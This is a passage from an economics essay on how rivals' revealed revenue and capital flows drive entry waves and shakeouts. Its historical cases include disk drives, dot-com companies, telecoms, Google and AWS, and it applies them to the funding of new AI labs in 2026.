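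Suppose a machine costs $1 and investors want a return of 7% a year. Jovanovic and Tse estimate upkeep at 3.9 cents a year. If the product's price falls by 20% a year, a new machine has to earn about 37 cents a year at first to pay for itself, and its owner scraps it after 11 years. If the price falls by 5% a year, the machine has to earn only 18 cents a year at first, and its owner scraps it after 31 years. The table applies the same calculation to the eight industries for which Jovanovic and Tse had complete data.

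| Product | Yearly fall in price | Years from launch to shakeout | Years according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Fluorescent lamps | 21% | 2 | 11 |
| DDT | 20% | 12 | 11 |
| Styrene | 6% | 31 | 27 |
| Electric shavers | 5% | 8 | 31 |
| Televisions | 5% | 33 | 31 |
| Zippers | 4% | 63 | 37 |
| Phonograph records | 3% | 36 | 46 |

The model accounts for about half of the variation, but its predictions for individual industries can be far off. Prices of shavers and televisions fell equally fast, yet the shakeout took 25 years longer to reach televisions. The gap depends partly on the start date used. Gort and Klepper dated the television industry from 1929, but another history puts the first commercial sales in 1947. Jovanovic and Tse also used a wider sample of 16 products, measuring from the start of rapid entry to the middle of the shakeout. By that measure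 televisions took only eight years. Tires and streptomycin took 21 and 22 years, although tire prices fell by 3% a year and streptomycin prices by 31%.

The evidence for the mechanism is better in air transport, where Jovanovic and Tse could see the age of the equipment. The planes of American airlines that left the industry averaged 17 years old, while those of surviving airlines were about ten. But failing airlines may also have old planes because they can't afford new ones.

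Other economists attribute shakeouts to falling demand, mergers after deregulation, or entrants discovering that they are not good enough. A new technology can also favor large producers and force out small ones. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) attributes the great shakeout among American tire makers in the 1920s to one such technology, the Banbury mixer, invented in 1916. Car sales, the obvious measure of demand for tires, do not seem to explain it.

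Most of these theories would predict an early shakeout in AI, because technical progress is rapid and the companies that can afford the most computing power have large advantages. But a handful of industries that made physical goods is a weak basis for estimating how early it would come.

### Winchester disk drives, 1977 to 1984

A Winchester drive stores a computer's data on rigid disks inside a sealed case. IBM developed the design for large computers, and by the late 1970s other companies were making smaller versions for small businesses. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (Christensen, 1993) describes how a series of new companies built the industry around ever smaller drives. The 5.25-inch drive, which became standard in personal computers, arrived in 1980 (Computer History Museum, *1980*).

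The industry is best known for the money investors lost on it. The classic account is Sahlman and Stevenson's *Capital market myopia* (1985). *Speculative Market Myopia*, a blog post by Novel Investor, repeats many of the figures from that study and from a book by the investor Seth Klarman. In *Short-Term America Revisited*, Gompers and Lerner (2003) use the same episode to show how venture capital funds can overreact to high share prices.

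| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Drive makers' yearly sales are $27 million | Gompers and Lerner |
| 1979 | Analysts forecast sales of $700 million for 1983 | Novel Investor |
| 1979 | Quantum starts up to make 8-inch drives | Christensen |
| 1980 | Analysts raise their forecast for 1983 to $1.1 billion | Novel Investor |
| 1980 | Seagate and Tandon ship 5.25-inch drives | Computer History Museum |
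| 1981 | Ten more manufacturers ship 5.25-inch drives | Computer History Museum |
| 1982–1983 | Venture funds make two-thirds of their investments in drive makers | Gompers and Lerner |
| Mid-1983 | Twelve listed drive makers are worth $5.4 billion | Novel Investor |
| 1983 | Sales reach $1.3 billion | Gompers and Lerner |
| End of 1984 | The same twelve are worth $1.5 billion | Novel Investor |

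The dates suggest that expected revenue may have attracted the early entrants, and share prices the rush that followed. At least a dozen manufacturers were shipping 5.25-inch drives by the end of 1981, although a few of them were making Seagate's design under license. They must have started work when the industry's sales were still small but forecast to become large. Most of the venture money came later, in 1982 and 1983, when share prices of computer hardware companies were soaring.

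There is some direct evidence that at least one entrant, Quantum, used revenue forecasts in its planning. An internal Quantum document included an article by an analyst, Roman, titled *Winchester boom to broaden*, as background on the market. Roman expected the worldwide market for 14-inch drives to pass $2.6 billion by 1984, and shipments of 8-inch drives, Quantum's own product, to more than double every year. Quantum may have entered even without such forecasts.

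Profit seems to have mattered less. The twelve listed companies together earned about $100 million a year in mid-1983, a quarter of it interest on their cash, and investors were paying 54 times earnings. Christensen notes that Shugart, a Xerox subsidiary, took in about $400 million from rigid drives after 1977 but never made a profit on them. Xerox closed it in 1985. A competitor that looked only at Shugart's sales would have misjudged the business.

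Sources disagree about how many drive makers received venture capital. Klarman counted 43 between 1977 and 1984, while Gompers and Lerner counted 19 in the early 1980s. Both accounts draw on Sahlman and Stevenson's study, so the counts may differ because they include different years and companies. Novel Investor mentions more than 70 competitors at the industry's peak, some of which presumably had other funding. The figures for the crash are much closer. The combined value of the twelve companies fell by 72%, and Gompers and Lerner found that the average listed drive maker lost 68% between October 1983 and December 1984.

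Sahlman and Stevenson argue that each investment looked sensible on its own but that together they were a disaster, and that investors already had the information to see this. Sales grew about 48-fold in five years, slightly more than forecast, but investors misjudged how many companies would share the market. Gompers and Lerner similarly suggest that investors sometimes value each company in a new industry as if it had no competitors. In terms of the entry rule, the investors were right that the market was large but overestimated each entrant's chance of winning.

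Several other causes could explain the timing of this entry wave. Small computers had created demand for small drives, and Winchester drives typically cost 30% less per unit of storage than the older design. In 1979 the American government clarified its rules on pension funds, which allowed the funds to put far more money into venture capital. Engineers also carried their knowledge between companies. Rodime, which introduced the first 3.5-inch drive in 1983, was founded by engineers who had left the computer maker Burroughs. These conditions would have encouraged entry even if nobody had known existing drive makers' sales.

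The entrants often avoided the leaders' main business, as we would expect if companies judge a rival's strength by its revenue. According to Christensen, the leading manufacturers concentrated on what their largest customers wanted and ignored new groups of buyers. Newcomers sold smaller drives to those buyers, improved the drives quickly and eventually also took over the established markets. Most of the large firms that had founded the industry had to leave it. An entrant that starts by serving neglected buyers can therefore still become a direct competitor.

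Fifteen years later, Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000) judged the boom more favorably in *Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength*. Only a handful of the startups had survived, but the American survivors and IBM together dominated the world market. By 1996 the industry was shipping more than 100 million drives a year and had revenue of close to $30 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*. Quantum was among the six largest manufacturers, though it had missed the change to 5.25-inch drives and lost nearly all its sales in the mid-1980s. It recovered only after the managers of a subsidiary took over with a new product.

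Bygrave and colleagues' account is compatible with Sahlman and Stevenson's, because an industry can do well after most of its early investors have lost their money. The industry's progress matters more than those losses for the question of racing. Ernst, in a paper for a 1997 conference, found that competition seemed to intensify even as a few companies held more and more of the market, with regular shakeouts and changes of leader.

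More entrants do not necessarily make companies race harder. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* finds that, among disk drive makers, companies behind the leader innovated more. The effect was weaker when there were many entrants, perhaps because each company had less reason to respond to any particular rival. In this industry, trailing a leader may have spurred innovation more than the number of entrants did.

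### Internet companies after 1995

Netscape, which made an early web browser, went public on August 9, 1995, and many accounts date the internet boom from that day. Venture capital began to grow rapidly in the same period, but many large investors took years to realize how good the opportunities were. By 1999, internet companies were receiving 39% of all venture investment, according to Gompers and Lerner. Nine of them were competing to sell pet food. The Nasdaq share index peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and had fallen to 1,185 by September 2002.

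Share prices were an unusually strong attraction in the dot-com era because a founder could hope to become rich without selling very much. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, cite research showing that a company could raise its share price by adding "dot com" to its name. They also cite several studies in which the number of visitors to a company's website helped predict its share price, even after controlling for traditional measures of performance.

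Revenue also had an influence, particularly after the 1998 Christmas season. Online sales exceeded the $2.3 billion that forecasters had expected. Goldfarb and colleagues read the coverage in major magazines and found plenty about customers and sales but very little about costs or profit margins. *Fortune* wrote that the $2.3 billion showed companies were "making money", when they were losing it. This is probably the clearest example in any of these industries of people mistaking revenue for proof of profitability.

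A year later, online Christmas sales had doubled or tripled again, but commentators now asked about profits. Investors learned in early 2000 that many internet companies had missed their profit targets, and share prices began to fall that spring. Strong revenue growth was not enough to sustain investment. Investors in AI may likewise accept revenue as evidence of success for several years and then quickly lose patience.

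Goldfarb and colleagues think the main error was a strategy called "Get Big Fast". Its supporters believed that the first company to win a large share of an internet market would keep it, so a startup had to spend heavily on growth before its rivals did. In November 1999 the venture capitalist Timothy Halley said that being number one was great and number two was pretty good, but "number three is why bother".

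In one model of venture investing, funds can see what other funds invest in but learn the results only later. After several funds have made large bets, the next one copies them even if its own information points to a smaller bet. Eventually the early bets fail, and the funds learn to invest on a smaller scale. But their investors can't tell large bets from small ones, and they know that the funds share in profits but not in losses. They therefore withdraw their money just as the funds start to use it better. This would explain why internet investment collapsed when it could have moved to more modest companies.

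Goldfarb and colleagues argue that too few internet companies may have started. Their data come from companies that sent business plans to a single venture fund between 1998 and 2002. Nearly half survived for five years, which is less than the two-thirds typical of new manufacturers but as good as or better than the rate in other young industries during their first shakeouts. Companies with venture funding were no more likely to survive than those without it. The researchers suggest that many people with ideas for good small businesses stayed out because they believed that only a very large company could succeed.

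This evidence makes it hard to argue that nearly all internet startups were hopeless, but it doesn't prove that more of them would have done well. A company can survive for years without earning a reasonable return, especially if it costs little to run. Goldfarb and colleagues also report an estimate that a dollar of venture capital invested in internet companies from 1995 to 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all the gain came from a few companies funded between 1995 and 1997, so investors who waited for several years of visible success mostly did badly.

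A similar belief about AI could weaken the link between revenue and entry. If investors think only two or three frontier developers can survive, they may respond to impressive sales by giving more money to the leaders and a few very large challengers. Total investment would rise, but founders with cheaper plans would find it harder to raise money or decide not to try.

### Telecoms to 2001

The telecom boom ran alongside the internet boom, but there is less evidence about what attracted its entrants. Gompers and Lerner report that telecom companies received 17% of American venture investment in 1999. They thought some of these companies' plans made no economic sense, such as building a second cable network in neighborhoods that already had one. By late 2001, venture investment across all industries had fallen by more than half within a few quarters.

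Rivals' revenue was at most one cause among several. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local telephone markets in the United States to new competitors, so entry would probably have risen even without news about sales. Telecom companies also expected to carry growing internet traffic, so they were betting partly on their customers' success. Share prices were also high until they crashed in 2000. The venture figures can't separate these causes, and they leave out the networks that established companies financed with shares and loans.

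Telecoms are a useful comparison for AI because companies have to pay for both networks and data centers long before they know how much customers will use them. Barbarino and Jovanovic's model describes how such an industry can overbuild, but it doesn't explain why so many companies take part.

### Markets that drew few entrants

Disk drives, internet companies and telecoms are a biased sample because they are famous for how many people invested in them and lost money. Suppose that 100 markets pass some revenue milestone and entry waves follow in ten of them. A historian who studies only those ten will find a milestone before every wave, although no wave followed the other 90 milestones. Even a historian who knew the true rate of 10% couldn't tell whether milestones make waves more likely without also knowing how often waves begin in markets that haven't passed one.

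According to Gompers and Lerner, promising fields such as advanced materials, energy technologies and micromanufacturing struggled to raise money at the height of the internet boom, while venture funds chased the most visible fields. This supports the idea that visible success attracts entrants, since the neglected fields had promise but little publicity. However, "promising" was Gompers and Lerner's judgment, and they give no sales figures for these fields. The example also suggests that a booming market draws some people and money that would otherwise have gone to other markets.

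Gort and Klepper's products are a fairer sample because they were not chosen for their booms, and some went a long time without an entry wave. The dates in Jovanovic and Tse imply that zippers had been on sale for at least 25 years before entry took off, and phonograph records for at least 27. Sales in those years may have been too small to attract competitors, or patents and trade secrets may have kept them out. Gort and Konakayama thought that public policy and other institutions might influence this first stage more than the entry wave, but their study begins after that stage ends.

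Even this sample leaves out failures, since it consists of major innovations that became established products. Agarwal's version also drops DDT and cryogenic tanks because American companies had stopped making them. A better test would start with every market in which a company earned a lot and compare those where outsiders knew about the earnings with those where they did not. That is difficult because companies partly control what outsiders know, and a company that fears competition has a reason not to disclose its profits.

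## Why companies publish or hide their profits

A company that hides good results from its rivals also hides them from investors, customers and people it wants to hire. Most private American companies can choose whether to publish their results, and they are more likely to do so when the results are good and they need money. Changes in the law that force some companies to publish against their wishes therefore give better evidence of how published figures affect entry than voluntary announcements do.

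### The trade-off in theory

If publishing profits cost nothing, companies would gain little from hiding them. Investors would assume that a company that didn't publish had poor results, so the best companies would publish, then the next best, until only the worst had no reason to publish. *Voluntary Disclosure Under Imperfect Competition* credits this result to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

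In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia modeled companies' decisions when publishing has a cost, such as business lost to rivals who learn from the figures. Suppose that companies are worth anything from zero to $100 billion, with every value equally likely, and that publishing costs each of them $10 billion. Those worth less than $20 billion then stay silent. Investors value each silent company at $10 billion, the average for that group, so a company worth exactly $20 billion gains nothing by publishing, which would also leave it with $10 billion. Doubling the cost raises the threshold for publishing to $40 billion. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001), Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls when the figures are more precise, because withholding them then does the company more harm.

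In this model the most successful companies always publish, because publishing costs every company the same amount. But great success may attract more rivals than modest success. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) describes an established company that wants to show good news to investors and bad news to a potential entrant, but both read the same figures.

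A company's best choice depends on whether a potential competitor would enter the market without knowing the company's profits. If the competitor would enter anyway, silence doesn't protect a successful company, and a struggling one may publish its poor results to keep the competitor out. If the competitor would enter only after learning that profits are high, a successful company has a strong reason to keep them secret. Secrecy about AI revenue would therefore have been more useful in 2023, when outsiders knew much less about demand, than in 2026.

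A company that needs capital may gain by publishing its profits, even if doing so attracts a rival. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, but investors who can't see its accounts value it at $40 billion. Publishing the accounts would correct the investors' estimate but attract a rival, reducing the company's value to $48 billion. If the company instead stays silent and raises $20 billion, investors will demand a third of the shares. With the new money the company is really worth $70 billion, so the original owners' two-thirds is worth $46.7 billion, less than the $48 billion they would have had by publishing.

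| New money raised | Original owners' stake if silent | Original owners' stake if they publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $48 billion |
| $5 billion | $48.9 billion | $48 billion |
| $10 billion | $48 billion | $48 billion |
| $20 billion | $46.7 billion | $48 billion |
| $40 billion | $45 billion | $48 billion |

The company publishes its profits only when it needs to raise more than $10 billion. Once investors notice that strong companies publish before raising large sums, they will pay less for a company that stays silent. If they value a silent company at $35 billion instead of $40 billion, the company will publish when it needs more than about $5.4 billion.

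Evidence from the United States supports the idea that companies disclose their finances because they need money. In *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision*, Almazan, Swem and colleagues (2025) found that less profitable companies with higher investment needs were more likely to go public. Afterwards, they could borrow from more lenders and at better rates.

A company with a few large investors can instead show them its accounts in private. Breuer notes in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?* that private companies tend to prefer this. Private disclosure becomes harder when a company needs more money than a few investors can supply.

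### What happened when the law forced companies to publish

European countries require limited-liability companies to publish full accounts but exempt smaller private ones, and each country sets its own size limits. The same limit affects a larger share of companies in some industries than in others. Breuer used these differences to compare industries within each country. Companies sometimes stay small to avoid the rules, so he calculated how many would have to publish full accounts if each industry had the same mix of company sizes in every country.

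Requiring another 10% of an industry's companies to publish their accounts raised the number of new companies each year by 6%. More companies also left, and the largest ones held less of the market. Requiring another 10% to have their accounts audited reduced the number of new companies by 11%. An audit is a fixed cost, which is hardest on small companies, and it gives outsiders no new figures.

Breuer checked the result on publishing against a change in Germany, which had hardly enforced its rules until 2007. When enforcement began, entry and exit rose in local industries where more companies had limited liability and so had to comply. *Entry and capital structure mimicking in concentrated markets* (Bernard, Kaya and Wertz, 2018) found that, after the same change, new companies in markets dominated by a few companies became much more likely to copy the established companies' mix of debt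 and equity, which suggests that entrants read the accounts closely.

In the United States, companies publish detailed accounts when they first sell shares to the public. Barrios, Choi and colleagues found in *Informing Entrepreneurs?* that these offerings were associated with a 1% to 4% rise in new local business registrations. The size of the rise was related to what the prospectus contained and how often people downloaded the company's filings. An earlier draft, *Informing Entrepreneurs*, estimated the rise at 4% to 10%. An offering also makes local employees rich, and some of them start businesses or spend more at existing ones, so the published information probably explains only part of the rise.

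*Initial public offerings and the local economy* (2024), by contrast, finds that relatively large offerings hurt the local economy, apparently by crowding out other companies in the same sector, and that this also slowed growth among businesses that rely on local demand. Relatively small offerings had no such effect. The two findings can both be true if people register more businesses but fewer of them grow.

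Forced disclosure can also weaken the companies that have to publish. *Uneven Regulation and Economic Reallocation* (Breuer and Breuer, 2022) found less employment and production in European industries more exposed to disclosure rules. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* found that the rules reduced the number of companies that innovate but not the industry's total spending on innovation. Smaller companies cut back, while larger ones benefited more from what they learned about others. If AI is similar, published accounts may help large rivals more than they encourage new ones to enter.

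These studies make it likely that published accounts attract some competitors, but the effects are small and were measured mostly in ordinary businesses. The European rules mainly affected medium-sized private companies, and none of the studies covers an industry where entry costs billions of dollars. If five companies were going to enter frontier AI anyway, a 6% increase in entry would add less than a third of a company. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts reveal far more about their market than a medium-sized manufacturer's accounts reveal about its own.

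### Google before its 2004 filing

Google hid its success unusually well. It repeatedly refused to confirm even how many people it employed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A success story that taps Silicon Valley's geeky roots*. In April 2002 the New York Times published *Google's Toughest Search Is for a Business Model*. Google had already made an operating profit of $11 million in 2001, and in 2002 it made $186 million on revenue of $348 million.

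Even the bankers who had agreed to sell Google's shares didn't know how well it was doing. *Google in the Plex*, a blog post with passages from Steven Levy's book about the company, describes how they found out on April 1, 2004. The chief financial officer showed them a slide with respectable profits, then apologized for showing the wrong slide. The real revenue and profits were more than twice as high.

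The public learned the figures later that month from Google's *Form S-1*. In it the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that Google had kept business information private and that "we believe this helped us against competitors", but that such information becomes more widely known as a company grows. The timing of publication wasn't entirely their choice, because the law required some private companies to report as if they were public. The founders wrote that the deadline for doing so had accelerated their decision to sell shares.

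Google's most important competitors were already pursuing search before it filed to go public, though InternetNews' *Google Files For $2.7B Public Offering* suggested that the filing could serve as a "how-to manual for competitors". In July 2003 Yahoo spent $1.6 billion on Overture, which sold search advertising, according to InternetNews' *Why Google is Trading Privacy for Cash*. At about the same time, Microsoft asked Google about a partnership or a takeover, and Google declined. By the time of the filing, Microsoft had announced that it would develop its own search technology.

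Yahoo and Microsoft could see that search advertising was profitable without seeing Google's accounts. Overture was a listed company, so anyone could read its results, and advertisers knew what they were spending. Secrecy may still have gained Google some time. Yahoo had used Google's search technology on its website since 2000 and still used it when Google filed. It might have turned against Google sooner if it had seen Google's profits for 2002.

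Google's published accounts didn't lead to a successful wave of new search companies. Google still had 65% to 70% of the world search market after Microsoft launched Bing, according to eWeek's *Google May Be Baiting Microsoft Bing as It Opens Up on Search*. Ten years after Google went public, Fortune (2014) listed its biggest competitors as Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, none of which had started as a search company. The accounts showed that the market was large, but also how far ahead Google was.

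### Amazon's cloud business

Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies. Until 2015, Amazon combined the service's results with those of advertising and other small businesses under the heading "North America, Other". Fortune's *We'll soon know more about Amazon's cloud business than ever before* (2015) explains that analysts could see this category growing quickly and guess the reason. Amazon reported $1.57 billion in cloud revenue for the first quarter of 2015, which AWSInsider (2015) described as roughly in line with estimates.

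When Amazon first disclosed results for AWS, its cloud business, they showed an operating profit of $265 million for the quarter, or 17% of sales. This was a surprise, because some people had thought Amazon was running AWS at a loss to benefit the rest of the company. iTnews' *AWS reveals US$5b annual revenue for first time* gives an operating profit of $660 million for 2014. Outsiders can often estimate revenue from what customers buy, but profit also depends on costs they can't see.

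Amazon's finance chief called the change "an appropriate way to look at our business" (Fortune, 2015), and managers didn't mention rivals when they explained it. Fortune also notes that regulators expect companies to report large and distinct businesses separately. Amazon may have published when it did because the business had grown large enough for regulators to expect it.

Competitors had again entered the market before Amazon disclosed its cloud results. That week, Schwartz (2015), in *The Schwartz Report*, described Microsoft, Google and IBM as existing competitors and wondered whether they would publish their own cloud figures. The news may have persuaded them to invest more, but it did Amazon no obvious harm. *Amazon Web Services Forges Ahead Like There Is No Competition* (Darrow, 2016) reports that a year later Amazon's cloud sales were growing by 64% a year, up from 49%, and its quarterly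 cloud profit had more than doubled to $604 million.

### Why AI companies announce revenue early

OpenAI and Anthropic began publicizing their revenue long before the law required it. The simplest explanation is that they need far more capital than Google did. Google was generating cash within a few years of its founding and felt little pressure to raise more. A frontier developer has to pay for computing power years before it knows what it will earn, so it needs to make sure investors don't underestimate its sales. Anthropic regularly gives its run rate in funding announcements, which fits this explanation.

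Revenue figures also help with hiring. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which are worth more to someone who believes the company will succeed. Customers also care about a supplier's finances, because a business that builds its products on an AI model will suffer if the supplier fails. Schwartz wrote in 2015 that cloud computing buyers wouldn't want their provider to lose money indefinitely.

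Leaks make it less useful for a company to hide its revenue. Google's internal growth projections leaked shortly before its first quarterly report, despite its reputation for secrecy, according to ClickZ's *Leaked Documents Detail Google's Ad Projections*. A company that expects its revenue to leak can announce it first, choosing the date and the measure. It can also correct a wrong figure, such as the higher of the two leaked run rates for OpenAI in September 2026.

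Securities law affects what companies publish and when. A private company can sell shares to selected investors without publishing its accounts, although it must not deceive them. It must publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, but Anthropic delayed this by almost five months by first submitting a confidential draft.

Some companies accept this exposure so that they can buy other businesses with publicly traded shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stock as Currency* gives the example of SpaceX, which in April 2026 secured the right to buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion in shares once SpaceX had gone public. Without a public share price, Cursor's owners would have found it harder to value those shares.

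These motives are mostly reasons to announce sales, which AI companies did for years without publishing profits. A high run rate impresses investors and customers without revealing the costs and margins that rivals would most like to see. Investors in a private funding round can ask for those figures, so the companies could show detailed accounts to their investors and give everyone else only a headline figure.

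The timing of these announcements makes their effect on entry hard to isolate. Companies often announce revenue when they are raising money, which is easier when investors are already enthusiastic about AI. That enthusiasm also makes it easier for new companies to raise money, so an increase in entry after an announcement may be due to the enthusiasm rather than the revenue figure.

### What silence could still achieve

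Many of those best placed to start or fund a rival already know how much the leading developers earn. Cloud companies that resell Claude see those sales directly and also compete with Anthropic. Suppliers of computing power know how much capacity a developer is buying. Investors who have studied one company's accounts can use what they learned when considering whether to back another, even if they have promised not to share the documents. Researchers who leave to found a company may know roughly how well their former employer's products sell.

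Silence would be more effective at hiding the figures from founders and investors without such connections, or from companies in other industries. It would also leave insiders without a public figure to show potential backers, who would have to rely on rumor. In the earlier worked example, a confirmed milestone raised the chance of a large market from 0.2 to 0.69 and made room for three entrants. If a rumor of the same milestone is three times as likely to spread in a large market as in a small one, it raises the chance to only 0.43, which makes room for two.

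But this assumes that nothing else reveals the size of the market. Once several AI companies have large sales, one company can hide little by keeping quiet, just as Google's secrecy could not hide Overture's results. A developer that kept quiet while its rivals published would also risk looking weak to investors. Developers would find it difficult to agree to keep quiet, since whichever company most needed money would have a reason to break the agreement.

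Companies can hide details longer than totals. Google kept secret its share of the money from ads it placed on other people's websites so that rivals couldn't promote a better deal. In May 2010 it revealed that it was keeping 32%, close to what website owners and analysts had long assumed.

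## New AI developers and the money behind them

Investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 neolabs since 2024, according to the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, whose count 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. Most of these companies have no revenue, and some have no product. Radical Ventures, another venture capital firm, counts just over 40 neolabs with $40 billion. Leonis includes robotics and scientific AI, which probably explains much of the difference. Both firms profit when such companies become more valuable, so their figures are more useful than their opinions about the companies' prospects.

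Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic could have helped new AI developers raise money in two ways. It may have convinced investors that the market was large. It also produced gains for the two companies' shareholders, employees and suppliers, who could then invest them in new companies. The second effect would have existed even if the revenue had stayed secret.

### How venture funds respond to success

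Venture funds study other companies' results. Gibbons (2022), in *Public Market Information and Venture Capital Investment*, matched visits to an online archive of securities filings with venture firms and found that the firms looked up companies in the same industry before most deals. *Do Venture Capital Investors Learn from Public Markets?* finds that funds are less likely to invest in stages, or to share a deal with other funds, when share prices are more informative. Both practices limit risk, so good public information seems to make investors more willing to take risks.

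OpenAI and Anthropic published no accounts before October 2026, so AI investors had to rely on run rates and on the accounts of listed companies. The accounts of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were probably the most informative. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centers rose from $3.8 billion in late 2022 to $51 billion three years later, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Launch Report* (2025). This showed that companies were spending heavily on AI, but not that their customers were paying enough to cover the cost.

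Experienced investors seem to react most to signals from the stock market. In *Venture capital investment cycles*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008) studied American venture investing from 1975 to 1998. When these signals improved, the funds with the most experience in an industry increased their investments in it more than other funds did, and their deals turned out about as well as before. This looks more like a sensible response to opportunities than panic buying.

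Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, examined what kind of company gets money in a boom. They followed 12,285 American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and measured how many others got theirs in the same quarter. A startup first funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) had a 20% chance of eventually going bankrupt, compared with 35% in a fairly busy one (the 75th percentile). But startups from busy quarters that reached the stock market were worth about $54 million more when they did (the average was roughly $300 million), and other inventors cited their patents more often. Investors seem to have taken bigger risks in busy quarters rather than simply lowered their standards, since lower standards should have made the successes smaller too.

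Plentiful capital probably leads investors to back riskier companies, though the two could also occur together because new technologies are risky and attract money. To separate these explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, often in old industries, but pension funds and university endowments tend to decide how much to give buyout and venture funds at the same time. A good period for buyout funds therefore leaves venture funds with more to spend, for reasons that have little to do with new inventions. The effect of capital on risk was larger when measured this way. A billion-dollar investment in a company without a product is therefore unsurprising in a hot market, whatever caused the market to rise.

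Venture funding also responds slowly to news. Gompers and Lerner explain that funds raise money only every two or three years, that they invest it gradually, and that their investors learn the results slowly. After the stock market crash of 1987, the flow of money into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989. Funding for new AI companies in 2026 may therefore reflect news from 2024 or 2025, and OpenAI's stalled revenue this autumn might not affect entry for a year or more.

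Investors have little evidence for judging a neolab between funding rounds. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they can sell anything. A drug company has to pass a series of clinical trials, and its valuation changes with the results. There are no agreed tests for a neolab, so investors look at who founded it, who has joined and how eager other investors are. When investors follow one another in this way, a neolab's valuation can keep rising without any news about its technology or customers. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

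### Researchers who leave to start companies

When a company goes public, its employees can usually sell their shares within months, and some use the money to take a risk. In *Going Entrepreneurial?*, Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2017) measured how many of them leave for startups. They studied about 800 biotechnology and computer companies that filed to go public between 1992 and 2006, some of which later withdrew. Better companies keep their staff for other reasons, so comparing companies that went public with those that withdrew would not isolate the effect of going public. The researchers isolated it by using chance falls in the stock market during the 60 days after a company files, which make the company more likely to withdraw.

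On average, 4.7% of employees left for startups within three years, but the estimate for companies that completed their IPO was 17.5%. Departures to established companies did not rise. The effect was stronger where employees' shares had probably gained the most value, though only among men, which suggests that new wealth was part of the reason. Acquisitions had about a quarter of the effect. The employee records covered 25 states but not California, where many AI companies are based. The published version, *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2025), finds that highly paid employees are the ones who leave for startups. A study by the economist Shai Bernstein, summarized by SSTI, similarly found that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after an IPO.

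Anthropic went public only in November 2026, so this effect cannot explain the neolabs that already exist. Private share sales may have made some AI researchers rich earlier, but researchers don't seem to need a sudden windfall to start a neolab. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs on its list combined. Google has been publicly traded since 2004, so its researchers could sell shares long before the AI boom. Google DeepMind is also older than OpenAI and Anthropic, which may explain some of its lead.

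Babina and Howell found that when companies spend more on research and development, more of their employees leave to join the founding teams of startups, usually in a different sector. The leading AI companies would therefore probably have lost some researchers to startups even if their sales had been disappointing.

AI researchers can raise more money for a new company on their reputation than they could put in from their savings. The founders of Mirendil, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025 after little more than a year there. By June 2026 they had raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation without a product (Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). In July another researcher, Miles Wang, was leaving OpenAI and negotiating to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug discovery company that did not yet have a name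 (Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*).

Investors may also think they can't lose everything by backing a famous researcher. Radical Ventures writes that a growing number of investors treat elite researchers as a kind of asset, because a larger company might pay for the team even if the business fails. In the earlier worked example, a single entrant could expect to win $4.8 billion before any milestone, just under the $5 billion cost of entry. If its backers could recover $1 billion by selling the team after a failure, the expected return would rise to about $5.7 billion, and entry would make sense even without news about revenue. But Radical also warns that there are few possible buyers, and that some hire a startup's staff in ways that leave its investors with little.

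### Chip and cloud companies as investors

Computing typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, according to Radical, and Nvidia has invested in more model developers than any venture fund has. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a new lab, which spends $3 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. If those chips cost 30% of their price to make, the chipmaker earns $2.1 billion in gross profit. It then breaks even if its stake is worth $2.9 billion, while an ordinary investor would need the stake to be worth the full $5 billion. Suppliers can therefore back companies that venture funds would reject.

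This advantage disappears if the lab would have bought the chips anyway, or if chips are so scarce that the supplier could have sold them to someone else. In those cases a supplier needs another motive, such as keeping a customer away from a competitor. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever (Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). Before the deal, Safe Superintelligence had mainly used Google's chips (余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). It has no product but expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

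Google's parent company, Alphabet, has backed Discovery Loop, founded by four former Google researchers. Reflection AI rents a data center from a rival's owner. It pays $150 million a month to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

Supplier finance lets revenue lead to entry even if no one learns anything from a revenue milestone. Customers pay AI companies, which buy computing power, and chip and cloud companies then use their profits to fund new developers. These suppliers are also among the investors best informed about how well AI is selling, so it is hard to tell whether Nvidia invests because it knows demand is strong or because it has the cash.

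### The entrants since 2023

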